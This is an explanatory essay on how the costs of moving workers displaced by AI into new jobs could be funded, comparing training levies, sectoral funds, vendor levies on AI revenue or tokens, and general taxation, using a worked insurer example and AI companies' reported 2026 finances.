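# Who Should Pay for Worker Transitions When AI Vendors Capture the Gains

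## What a worker transition is and how it can be paid for

A worker transition is the move from a job that AI has ended or changed to other work, including any time without pay in between. The worker loses wages, spends months searching, often pays course fees, and sometimes ends up with a lower wage. Ways of sharing the financial costs are older than current AI. According to Cedefop's *Training fund*, a reference page from the EU's vocational training agency, many countries set up funds in the 1960s and 1970s that were financed by a charge on employers. A newer proposal is to charge AI vendors, the companies that sell AI models and services.

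### One hundred support jobs

Suppose an insurer in a European country pays 100 people €30,000 a year each to answer customers' questions. It buys an AI service from a vendor in another country for €1 million a year, finds that the service can do the work, and dismisses all 100. These figures are invented. The insurer is a deployer, meaning an employer that uses AI in its own work.

Together, the workers lose €3 million a year until they find other jobs, and after that they lose any difference if their new jobs pay less. The insurer deploying the service saves the €3 million and pays the vendor €1 million of it, so it gains €2 million a year once it has covered redundancy pay and installation costs. If competitors buy similar services and cut their premiums, the insurer has to cut its own, and the gain goes to its customers. Customers may also get faster or worse answers.

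The vendor takes in €1 million, but its gain is smaller because it has to pay for computers and staff. The most a government could take without driving the vendor out of the market is its rent, the profit above what it needs to stay. A vendor with large sales may still show no profit. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a survey of options for American lawmakers, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

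The deployer's state loses revenue at first. If wages bear 35% in tax and social contributions and profits bear 25%, the state gives up €1.05 million a year and recovers at most €0.5 million from the insurer's higher profit, not counting any unemployment benefit it pays. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that payroll taxes apply only to human labour, so a firm can reduce its tax bill by automating. Any profit the vendor makes arises abroad, and even the vendor's home state may collect little tax on it. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, observes that multinational AI companies can move ownership of their intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries.

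Something similar happened on a larger scale at Salesforce, an American software company. It went from 9,000 support staff to roughly 5,000 in 2025 after it deployed its own AI agents, according to Digital Watch's *Salesforce cuts 4,000 support jobs as AI handles half of customer queries*. Salesforce reports that the agent resolves 63% of customer questions on its help site, with satisfaction scores about the same as for human staff. But Salesforce is both the vendor and the deployer, so the savings stayed in the company that supplied the technology.

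Replacing all 100 workers with AI is a severe case, and most employers are doing less. In a survey of 321 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner (2026), 31% had made or planned AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff up to early 2027, while 85% were expanding what their human agents do. Gartner (2026) separately forecast that half of the companies that blamed AI for cutting staff would rehire for similar work by 2027, and judged that the wider economy had influenced most recent cuts. In a real case, any scheme reserved for workers displaced by AI would also need someone to decide how many of the 100 jobs would have been lost anyway in a weak market.

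### Five ways to raise the money and spend it

Every scheme has to settle what it charges, who collects, who decides on the spending and who receives.

| Instrument | What it charges | Who collects | Who decides on spending | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training levy | Employers' payroll | The state or a national training body | Government, often with employers and unions | Mostly employers, for training current staff |
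| Individual learning account | Nothing itself; it draws on a levy or on taxes | Whoever collects that levy or tax | The worker, from approved courses | The training provider, on the worker's behalf |
| Sectoral fund | Payroll or headcount in one industry | Usually the fund or a body acting for it | Employers' associations and unions | Firms and workers in that industry |
| Vendor levy | An AI vendor's revenue, or the tokens it sells | The tax authority | The legislature | Whomever the law names |
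| General taxation | Wages, spending and profits | The tax authority | The legislature, budget by budget | Unemployed people and public training services |

A training levy is a compulsory charge on employers, usually a share of payroll. Cedefop lists rates of 0.24% in Greece, 0.7% in Ireland and between 0.55% and 1% for continuing training in France. Under a levy-grant system, every employer pays in and applies for grants. Some countries instead use "train or pay", which charges only employers that train less than a set minimum. Pooling the money is meant to stop firms that never train from poaching the staff of firms that do. Because of this purpose, grants go mainly to employers for people already on their payroll, which the 100 support workers no longer are. There are exceptions, such as the levy in Cyprus, which also pays for courses for the unemployed.

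Individual learning accounts give a training credit to the worker, who keeps it after changing employers or being dismissed. A support worker could use one to train for a different occupation without asking the insurer. The accounts need outside funding. France finances them through an employer levy, while in Singapore the government pays the course fee. The OECD's *Financial incentives to address barriers to adult learning*, a 2019 chapter written for Australia, warns that such accounts generally cover fees but not the wages a person gives up while studying.

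Employers and unions usually create sectoral funds through collective agreements. The Netherlands has about 100, by Cedefop's count, and Germany has only a few, such as the scaffolders' fund, which takes 2.5% of payroll. Denmark's industry fund charges employers €70 per employee a year. It repays workers the full course fee and 85% of lost wages for up to ten days. In Italy, employers and unions must both agree to every training programme, according to the OECD. People who know the trade therefore choose the courses, but they have less reason to pay for a worker to move to another industry.

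Most vendor levies are still proposals. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a bill that three Democratic members of the US House of Representatives introduced in 2026. It would charge large AI companies either 2% of the value of their tokens, the small units of text or data that a model processes, or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever raises more. Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower and increase as it rises above that. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care, so a dismissed support worker would be offered a job but not necessarily training. One sponsor, Greg Casar, argued in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, so the state could base a tax on those counts.

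Irwin and colleagues define their token tax as a surcharge at the point of sale, so a 10% rate adds $0.10 to each dollar of billed tokens. They would collect it where customers use the AI, regardless of where the model runs, which suits a country whose vendors are all foreign. But they would exempt business-to-business sales to avoid discouraging investment, and that exemption would cover the insurer's purchase. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, another American proposal, would be funded by contributions from AI firms, but Kelly has given no amount and has not settled whether the contribution would be a tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

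General taxation can pay for living costs as well as courses, and it doesn't need a new body to collect the money. *Resilient by Design*, a proposal for two layers of support, would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one. If unemployment were large and lasting, the emphasis would shift to an income guarantee. But about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, Ramzanali notes, so other workers would pay most of the cost of supporting the 100 workers.

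### Who owes a tax and who ends up poorer

Tax law names a taxpayer, who owes the money, and sometimes a separate remitter, who hands it over. For example, a shop remits the sales tax that its customers owe. Incidence describes who is worse off because of the tax once prices, wages and profits have adjusted, and legislators cannot set it by law.

Workers can end up bearing most of a payroll charge levied on employers. Iraizoz (2024), in *Will Workers Pay The Employer National Insurance Contributions Rise?*, sets out the standard reasoning for Britain's charge. When staff cost more, firms want fewer of them, which pushes wages down. Firms generally respond more strongly to a change in wages than workers do, so workers bear most of the cost. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, assumes in *Costing of charging NICs on salary-sacrificed pension contributions*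 (2026) that 76p of every extra £1 of employer tax eventually comes out of real wages and 24p out of profits. This takes time because firms find it hard to cut wages they have already posted, and Iraizoz cites an OBR forecast in which workers bear about 60% at first. Workers can also lose in other ways. In Finland, firms facing higher payroll taxes replaced low-skilled workers with high-skilled ones and invested less.

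A training levy falls on the same base. At 1%, the insurer would have paid €30,000 a year on its 100 support workers' wages. If the British assumption held, about €23,000 of that would in the long run have come out of employees' pay, and the support staff would have helped finance the fund for years before they lost their jobs.

Vendors can also shift a charge to their customers by raising prices. Pass-through is the share of a tax that a seller recovers this way. With full pass-through, a 3% levy on the insurer's €1 million contract would cost the insurer €30,000, and the vendor would lose only any sales lost to the higher price. The actual share depends on how easily buyers and sellers can turn down the deal.

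### Take-up and two kinds of deadweight loss

Take-up is the share of eligible people or firms that use a scheme. If all 100 support workers have a right to a free course and 30 enrol, take-up is 30%. Price only partly explains low take-up. The OECD found that just 24% of Australian adults who had done no training in 2012 said there had been any they wanted to do. Cost mattered most to the unemployed. Of those who wanted to train but did not, 40% gave it as the reason. Take-up also varies with firm size. In Ireland, 3% of firms with fewer than ten employees took part in training supported by one levy-funded scheme, against 79% of firms with 50 to 249. Writing about similar gaps in Italy, the OECD warned that money can flow from small companies to larger ones.

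Economists use "deadweight loss" for two unrelated problems, and a levy that pays for training can have both.

In the study of training subsidies, deadweight is the share of the subsidy that pays for training that would have happened anyway. If a fund pays €1,000 each for 100 courses, and 60 of the participants would have taken the same course at their own or their employer's expense, deadweight is 60%. The fund has spent €100,000 to add 40 courses, or €2,500 per extra course. The OECD cites Italian training funds as a case of high deadweight because they spend much of their money on health and safety courses that the law already requires. Measured rates vary widely between schemes.

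Excess burden is the value lost because a tax changes behaviour, over and above the revenue it raises. Imagine that vendors can supply an AI service at a constant cost of €100 a unit and sell 1,000 units at that price. A tax of €10 lifts the price to €110, and sales fall to 900. The state collects €9,000. The 100 units that customers gave up had been worth between €100 and €110 to them, on average €105 if demand falls in a straight line, and would have cost €100 to supply. About €5 of value disappears with each:

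½ × €10 × 100 = €500

Doubling the tax to €20 cuts sales by 200 and quadruples the loss to €2,000, while revenue rises only to €16,000. A tax on rent alone would in principle avoid the loss, because it gives a seller no reason to sell less. Iraizoz mentions taxes on excess profits as an alternative to payroll charges for much the same reason.

The €500 is a loss only if the price of the service already covered any harm it did to other people. Faivre and Cen contrast the usual account with the view of the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that a tax can improve a market by making buyers and sellers pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. On that view, some of the lost sales might be welcome.

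### Five tests

A fair and workable way of paying for transitions has to meet five criteria, and a funding instrument may meet only some of them.

1. Does the payer match the gainer? The payer here means whoever is poorer after prices and wages adjust. A levy that the insurer pays and its staff absorb fails, whatever the statute says.

2. Does the money reach those who lose? Grants for current employees miss the 100 support workers altogether. A vendor levy can miss them too, since, as Faivre and Cen note, a legislature may spend the revenue on something else unless the law reserves it.

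3. Does it add anything? Deadweight is one way to fail. Another is for a new fund to replace public spending that was already there.

4. Is it enough? A 1% levy on the old payroll and a 3% levy on the AI contract both come to €30,000 a year, or €300 for each dismissed worker, about half a week's wages. Pooling helps, because most firms that pay in are not dismissing 100 people that year. It helps less if many of them do so together, and a payroll levy also shrinks as the jobs go.

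5. Does it arrive in time? Rent and food bills continue from the month the wages stop. A fund that has collected for years can pay at once, if its rules allow it to. The House bill's higher rates would start only after unemployment had risen, when the first people dismissed might have been out of work for months.

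## Who receives the gains from AI

A levy on AI vendors charges those who gain from AI only if vendors are among them, and their sales suggest they are. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its amended securities filing, covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic 2026) reports that the company sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

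An AI vendor can have high revenue and a high share price without earning any profit or rent. Revenue is what customers pay. Accounting profit is revenue minus the costs that accounting rules assign to the period. Rent is profit above the minimum the owners would have accepted, and it appears in no company's accounts because nobody records that minimum. A share price reflects the profits investors expect in later years.

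### One dollar through the supply chain

In the earlier example, the vendor receives 33 cents of each dollar the insurer saves in wages, and the other 67 cents go to the insurer or its customers.

Suppose the vendor's costs took the same share of its revenue as Anthropic's did in the third quarter. Sacra, a company research firm, calculates that Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, so this spending took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. The spending covered more than answering customers' requests. At the same rate, 19 of the vendor's 33 cents would go to cloud companies and other owners of computers. Staff and other costs would take 15 more, leaving the vendor about a cent short. The 33–67 split is invented, but the split within the vendor's share is based on real accounts.

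Profits are larger further up the supply chain. The table compares Anthropic with its rival OpenAI and with Nvidia, which designs the chips that many AI models run on. The OpenAI figures come from documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, as reported by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| Company and quarter (2026) | Revenue | Operating result | Result per dollar of revenue |
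|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to 25 October | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit | 67 cents profit |
| Anthropic, to 30 September | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | 3 cents loss |
| OpenAI, to 30 September | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) | $1.09 loss |

By its own adjusted measure, which excludes staff pay in shares and some charitable charges, Anthropic made a profit of 15 cents per dollar of revenue. By contrast, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in one quarter, more than Anthropic and OpenAI together took in from their customers.

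Much of Nvidia's profit may be rent, though some of it rewards past research and risk. Not all of it comes from value that AI has already created for deployers, because investors and cloud companies are paying for a good part of the chips in advance of the AI income they hope to earn. Nvidia keeps the money whether or not that income arrives. Its data centre sales came to $107.6 billion in the quarter, about four times the two developers' combined revenue. The true gap between chip sales and AI income is smaller, because other companies also sell AI services and many buyers use the chips in their own products.

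Cloud companies sit between the chip makers and the developers. Those that run the largest data centres accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's sales in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing. Such purchases reduce a company's cash sooner than its profit. A company that pays $60 billion for chips loses that cash at once, but if it spreads the cost over five years, its accounting profit falls by only $12 billion a year. It can therefore report a healthy profit while its free cash flow, the cash it generates minus what it spends on equipment and buildings, is negative.

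In return, cloud companies get long contracts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years and agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts that reached the press. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than its total revenue that year, which was $13.07 billion.

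Some suppliers also own shares in AI developers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". A partner that sells computing to an unprofitable developer can gain from both the fees and a rise in the developer's share price.

### How a vendor can be worth a trillion dollars without a profit

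OpenAI made an operating loss of $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 龙 (2026), *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, a Chinese-language article based on reporting by The Information. The company had revenue of $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion on delivering its services, mostly on running its models, which left a gross margin of 39%. But it also spent $8.6 billion on research and development, including training new models. Its employees still gained, receiving share awards of more than $2.3 billion, equal to about 40% of revenue.

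If customers leave OpenAI as soon as a rival has a better model, the company has to keep spending on research just to stay in the market, and there is no rent to tax. If a technical lead lasts, that spending is an investment, and the rent will come later.

Investors in these companies are betting on the second case. Take an invented company that loses €1 billion a year for three years and then earns €10 billion a year indefinitely. To an investor who wants a 10% annual return, it is worth about €73 billion today:

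(€10bn ÷ 0.10) ÷ 1.10³ − €2.5bn ≈ €73bn

The €2.5 billion is the present value of the three years of losses. If competition limits later profits to €2 billion a year, the company is worth only about €13 billion, although its current accounts look the same. By the same arithmetic, a company whose profits never grow would need to earn $150 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Its valuation is therefore a forecast that it will capture far more than it does now. Opinions on that forecast differ widely. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

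A rising valuation can increase a company's reported loss. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, far more than its operating loss. Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are debts that the lender can exchange for shares, so they become more valuable as the company does, and the company records the increase as a loss. Over nine months, these effects helped produce a net loss of $104 billion, compared with an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

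The choice of tax base therefore matters. A 3% charge on revenue would have cost Anthropic about $510 million in the third quarter, nearly doubling its operating loss unless it raised its prices. A tax on profit would have collected nothing from it, and where the law lets companies carry losses forward, the losses would also reduce its tax in later years. A tax on gains from selling shares could reach founders, staff and investors, but it would raise money only when they sell, and the amount would vary with the market.

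The 3% charge would have raised about $0.8 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI together. A 1% tax on Nvidia's operating profit would have raised nearly as much. But Nvidia's main business is selling chips, so a levy on sales of AI models and services would miss most of its gain.

Even revenue needs a careful definition, because developers count partner sales differently. Dina notes that Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, one developer could report $100 and the other $80. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges for tokens, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so a charge on tokens sold would cover much the same business as a charge on revenue.

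### What decides the vendor's share

The most a vendor can charge depends on the customer's next best option. Sometimes that is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on computers of their choice. Suppose the insurer could run an open-weight model for €400,000 a year, but the model could do the work of only 80 of the 100 support workers. The insurer would save €2.4 million in wages, leaving it €2 million better off. The vendor's service would save €3 million in wages, so if it cost more than €1 million, the insurer would be better off with the open-weight model.

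If the open-weight model improves and can do the work of 95 people, the insurer would be €2.45 million better off using it, and the most the vendor can charge falls to €550,000. The vendor's revenue drops by almost half, but all 100 workers still lose their jobs if the insurer keeps the vendor's service. Competition can therefore reduce the vendor's taxable gain without reducing the harm to workers.

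Switching costs, by contrast, let a vendor charge more. An insurer that has built its claims system and staff procedures around one service has to test and connect a replacement before it can leave. If switching would cost the equivalent of €150,000 a year, the vendor can charge up to €700,000 instead of €550,000.

Competition is already affecting prices. Price reductions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to its filing. OpenAI has made "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). So far, growing use has more than made up for this, and Anthropic's revenue still rose by more than $5 billion between the two quarters. Anthropic's largest customers may have some bargaining power. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought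 in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Together they account for 74% of revenue, or about $2.2 million each on average.

When computing power is scarce, more of the money from AI goes to whoever owns the chips. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. The company attributes the increase mainly to $5 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than its long-term supply. It plans to replace the short-term contracts with cheaper capacity and has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its profit will rise if its computing costs fall and competitors don't force it to cut prices, but it will still owe the committed money if demand is lower than expected.

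### What deployers and users keep

Deployers may gain from extra sales as well as lower wage costs. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes field experiments at an online retailer that used AI in several parts of its business, including a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. Across four uses that raised sales, the increase came to between $4.63 and $5.18 per consumer a year. The retailer's profit from these sales would be smaller. Some of the extra purchases may also have replaced purchases at other shops, in which case the retailer gained more than the economy did.

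Users benefit whenever a service is worth more to them than they pay for it. Economists call the difference consumer surplus, and it isn't part of the vendor's revenue. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) derives a way to approximate a household's benefit from ChatGPT. For a small improvement, the benefit is roughly the time the household already spends on a task, multiplied by the value of that time and by the proportional gain in efficiency. A hypothetical household that spends 100 hours a year on online paperwork, values an hour at €15 and becomes 10% more efficient gains about €150 a year, and it pays the vendor nothing if it uses a free version.

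The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate that American users gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024. They based this on how much money people said they would want to go without it for a month. Such answers are uncertain, but even a quarter of that amount would exceed OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2025.

Most of the gains from past technologies also appear to have gone to their users. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit from new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest reached consumers through lower prices. His figure is an average over half a century and many industries, most of which did not depend on a few companies with scarce chips, so it is a weak guide to how much AI vendors will keep. It also refers to profit, so it can't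 be compared directly with the 33 cents the insurer's vendor receives in revenue.

### Workers who keep their jobs

Workers who produce more with AI could share in the gains through higher pay. In the United States, output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Hourly pay has recently grown more slowly than output per hour. In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% while labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). These figures imply that hourly pay grew at an annual rate of about 2.9%, before inflation.

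Labour's share of income is the cost of labour per unit of output divided by the price of that output, so it falls when prices rise faster than unit labour costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* shows that the share was 52.8% in that quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947.

Most of the fall in workers' share of U.S. national income came before generative AI. The share fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) to 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*), and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026). AI may have contributed to the latest drop, from 53.7% to 52.8% in one quarter, but the national figure can't separate its effect from those of weaker bargaining power, higher prices, or changes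 in which industries are growing.

The income that workers are missing has not become profit at the leading developers either. Crosby reports that American corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter, a figure that official statistics state at an annual rate. That quarter, Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million and OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion. Almost all of the increase must have gone to other companies.

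### Which version of the premise holds

According to the figures, AI vendors' revenue is growing fast, and their shares are very valuable for as long as investors expect large profits. The figures don't show that the leading developers already make enough profit to pay for worker transitions, though Nvidia does. Deployers and their customers probably keep much of the value too, but nobody has measured their share across the economy. When a country imports AI services, the vendor's revenue leaves as licence fees, but the country can still tax any savings that local deployers keep.

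Weaker competition would change this. Without the open-weight model or any other rival service, the insurer would pay up to the €3 million it saves. A vendor with costs of €1.03 million, the same proportion of current revenue as Anthropic's in the third quarter, could make almost €2 million a year from a contract that now loses it about €30,000. The insurer would have little saving left to pass on to its customers.

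A dominant vendor might also favour its own products. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models vertical foreclosure, in which a company gives worse service to businesses that it both supplies with AI and competes against. It puts the resulting loss to users and dependent businesses at $25 billion to $65 billion a year for Google alone, but presents these figures as illustrations of scale that depend on its assumptions. A tax on vendors' rent could raise substantial sums in a market like that, though it would raise nothing from the insurer's vendor today.

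## Arguments about who should pay

The insurer and its customers get most of the gain from replacing the 100 support workers, while the vendor roughly breaks even. Whether that matters depends on why anyone should pay for the workers' transition. People who want to charge AI companies usually argue that those who gain should pay or that those who cause a loss should pay. Others would charge the richest, spread the cost across everyone, or have the workers pay part of it themselves.

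### The grounds and the payers they pick out

The argument from gain rests on the moral premise that nobody should keep all the benefit of a change while other people bear all its costs. In the example, the insurer gains €2 million a year only because 100 people no longer receive wages. On this argument, the vendor would owe very little. The insurer should pay for as long as it keeps the saving, and its customers should pay once competition has forced premiums down.

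But people often gain from other people's losses without owing them anything. If a restaurant closes because a better one across the road took its customers, nobody expects the better one to pay for the closure. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, adds that a new tax on AI is unnecessary because existing taxes on profits and capital income already capture unusually high returns. A supporter of a new tax can agree that the insurer has done nothing wrong and still doubt that existing taxes are enough. In the example, the tax on the insurer's extra profit replaces less than half of the tax the state loses on wages, and the state has more people to help until the workers find new jobs.

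Another argument is that whoever causes a loss should pay for it. If a firm can leave part of the cost of its decision to others, it will make that decision too often. On this view, the insurer should pay because it chose to dismiss the workers. But the vendor built the service, and customers would have left an insurer that charged more, so responsibility is hard to assign. Faivre and Cen consider choosing the right company in the AI supply chain a persistent difficulty for any AI tax. Economists raise the deeper objection that losing a job to a better technology isn't the kind of harm a polluter does. Defenders reply that some of the cost falls on people with no part in the decision, such as the taxpayers who fund unemployment benefits.

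The ability-to-pay principle assigns costs by wealth, regardless of where the money came from. If society owes help to displaced workers, and a euro matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, the rich should provide most of that help. The insurer's wealthier shareholders would contribute, but so would a surgeon or a landlord with no connection to AI. The vendor would not contribute as a company because it makes no profit, and its well-paid staff would pay tax in their own country. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Waldenström, 2024) warns that overly progressive taxes could weaken work incentives and growth. Companies can also move their profits, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that tax havens will prevail if countries don't cooperate. These are reasons to limit the tax rate, but they don't show that poorer people should pay instead. Research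 by Kleven and Zidar, cited in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026), suggests that automation may even strengthen the case for progressive taxes on wages.

A person who chose support work in 2010 could hardly have known that AI would learn to do it. Most people would want insurance against this risk, but private companies would struggle to sell it, because many claims could arrive at once and the people most likely to lose their jobs would be the keenest to buy it. On this view, the state should provide the cover, and everyone should pay for it through taxes or social contributions. But then a hospital that has dismissed nobody helps pay to retrain the insurer's former staff, while the insurer keeps its €2 million. Varying the premium can reduce this problem by charging more to firms that add to the risk, while still spreading the basic risk across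 everyone. American states already charge employers more for unemployment insurance if more of their former staff claim benefits.

The case for charging workers is that they keep the skills they learn. If a former support worker trains as an electrician, she gets the higher pay and can take the skill to any employer. People should normally pay for what they keep, so each of the 100 should pay part of the cost of a course. But training may restore only part of the income a worker lost to AI. A worker who earned €30,000, pays €5,000 for a course and then earns €28,000 is earning less than before, and she had to pay for the course after her wages had stopped. It would be fairer to charge workers later, and only on any pay above their old wage. Someone else would then have to provide most of the money at first.

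### Why economists treat a lost job differently from pollution

When the insurer stops buying support work, the workers lose their wages and the insurer saves the same amount. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a loss that reaches people through prices and is offset by other people's gains. Pollution is different, because when a factory poisons a river, the fishermen lose their catch and nobody else receives it. A tax that discouraged every pecuniary loss would also have discouraged employers from replacing typists with word processors. Even Faivre and Cen, who support taxing AI, accept that replacing labour "is not itself an externality", though they think it can have wider effects that are externalities.

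The gains offset the losses only if the workers find other work. If all 100 are unemployed for a year, they lose €3 million, the insurer gains €2 million and the vendor breaks even, for a total loss of €1 million. Customers get the same answers as before, but producing them now takes €1 million of computing and staff time, while 100 people produce nothing. If the workers move straight into jobs at the same pay, the total gain is €2 million. Gains and losses are equal if the workers earn a third of their old wages in the first year, the equivalent of four months' work. This calculation uses wages as the value of what people produce and excludes the value of their free time.

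The economists' reply is weakest when something stops workers from moving or makes prices misleading. Faivre and Cen point out that AI can reduce the value of the same skill in many occupations at once, which leaves a support worker with fewer similar jobs to move to. The insurer also has no reason to count the state's lost taxes or the benefits the state pays. Some automation also saves very little, because firms are almost indifferent between a worker and a machine for the last task they automate, as Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* If taxes and problems in the labour market already keep employment too low, automating that task costs society more than the firm saves.

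These are reasons to charge the insurer for the part of the loss that nobody's gain offsets, but not for the full €3 million.

### Compensation that is possible and compensation that people receive

In the 1930s, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never actually pay them.

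Suppose each support worker spends six months unemployed and then takes a job that pays 10% less. Each loses €16,500 in the first year, or €1.65 million for all 100. The insurer gains €2 million, so it could cover the whole loss and keep €350,000. From the second year, it could make up the difference in pay and keep €1.7 million a year. The change passes the test even if the workers receive nothing.

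Getting the money to the workers is harder once competition has spread the gain. If the insurer has 500,000 customers and passes on the whole saving, each gains €4 a year. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) identifies a more general obstacle. If a government could charge each type of worker a different fixed sum, it could always share out the gains from new technology so that everyone benefited. In practice it sees what people earn but not what type of worker they are, so it has to use taxes that change how people behave, which uses up part of the gain. In the example, if the tax and its administration cost more than about 21% of the money the workers receive, the first year's gain can't cover full compensation.

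Costinot and Werning are more optimistic in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*. They find that technological progress is always welcome if a government uses its tax tools as well as it can, even when those tools are limited. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also model a government that leaves taxes unchanged. In the model, cheaper automation makes people in routine jobs worse off under the existing American tax system.

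### The AI Layoff Trap

Most arguments for charging deployers appeal to fairness towards workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that a tax on automation could be justified even to someone who cares only about company profits. When a firm dismisses workers, they spend less, and much of the spending they cut would have gone to other firms.

Their model has N identical firms in one industry. A firm saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI, on each job it automates. Each further job is harder to automate, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. Each automated job also reduces the industry's sales by l, because the dismissed worker replaces only part of the lost wage and so spends less on the industry's products. All N firms share the lost sales equally, so the firm that automates bears only l/N.

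A firm stops automating when the saving on the next job no longer covers the difficulty and its own share of the lost sales. If the state charges a tax of t for each automated job, the share of jobs that each firm automates is:

(s − t − l/N) ÷ k

If the firms chose together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss and automate (s − l) ÷ k. The corrective tax makes each firm pay for the part of the loss that falls on its rivals:

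t = l × (1 − 1/N)

Suppose the wage is 1, s = 0.6, l = 0.4, N = 10 and k = 1. Without a tax, each firm automates 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56 of its jobs. The corrective tax is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which reduces that share to 0.6 − 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.20. At an annual wage of €30,000, the tax is €10,800 a year for each automated job, and a firm with 100 support jobs automates 20 of them instead of 56.

If each of the ten firms automates 56 jobs, each earns €134,400 a year less than if none had automated. If they all stop at 20, each earns €60,000 a year more than if none had automated. Without the tax, each firm still automates 56, because that is its most profitable choice whatever the others do. For the same reason, a promise to hold back wouldn't last.

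These profit figures exclude the tax, which is €216,000 per firm. Firms get the full benefit of restraint only if the state returns the money to them. If it keeps the money, each firm ends up €156,000 below its starting profit, which is worse than in the untaxed race. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a refund to firms leaves workers uncompensated, and they suggest spending the revenue on income support and retraining. Workers would spend some of that money in the industry, so firms would recover part of it, but the state can't use the same revenue both to refund firms in full and to pay for transitions.

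The model gives a reason to help workers as well as to tax firms. The value of l is 0.4 if workers spend half their income on the industry's products and replace a fifth of their lost wages. If better support and retraining let them replace three-fifths, l falls to 0.2 and the corrective tax to 0.18. If their new jobs paid more than the old ones, the tax would become a subsidy. By contrast, a tax on profits takes the same share of profit however much a firm automates, so it doesn't change the firm's decision. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, doesn't change it either.

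The size of the tax depends heavily on assumptions that don't fit the insurer well. Few people spend half their income on one industry's products. If support workers spend 5% of their income on insurance, l is 0.04, the tax is €1,080 per job, and automation falls only from 59.6% to 56%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one industry understates the problem, since layoffs reduce spending everywhere. But the owners of firms spend money too, and with the original figures, the problem disappears once they spend two-thirds of their profits on the same firms' products. They are unlikely to spend that much in one industry but might come closer across the whole economy.

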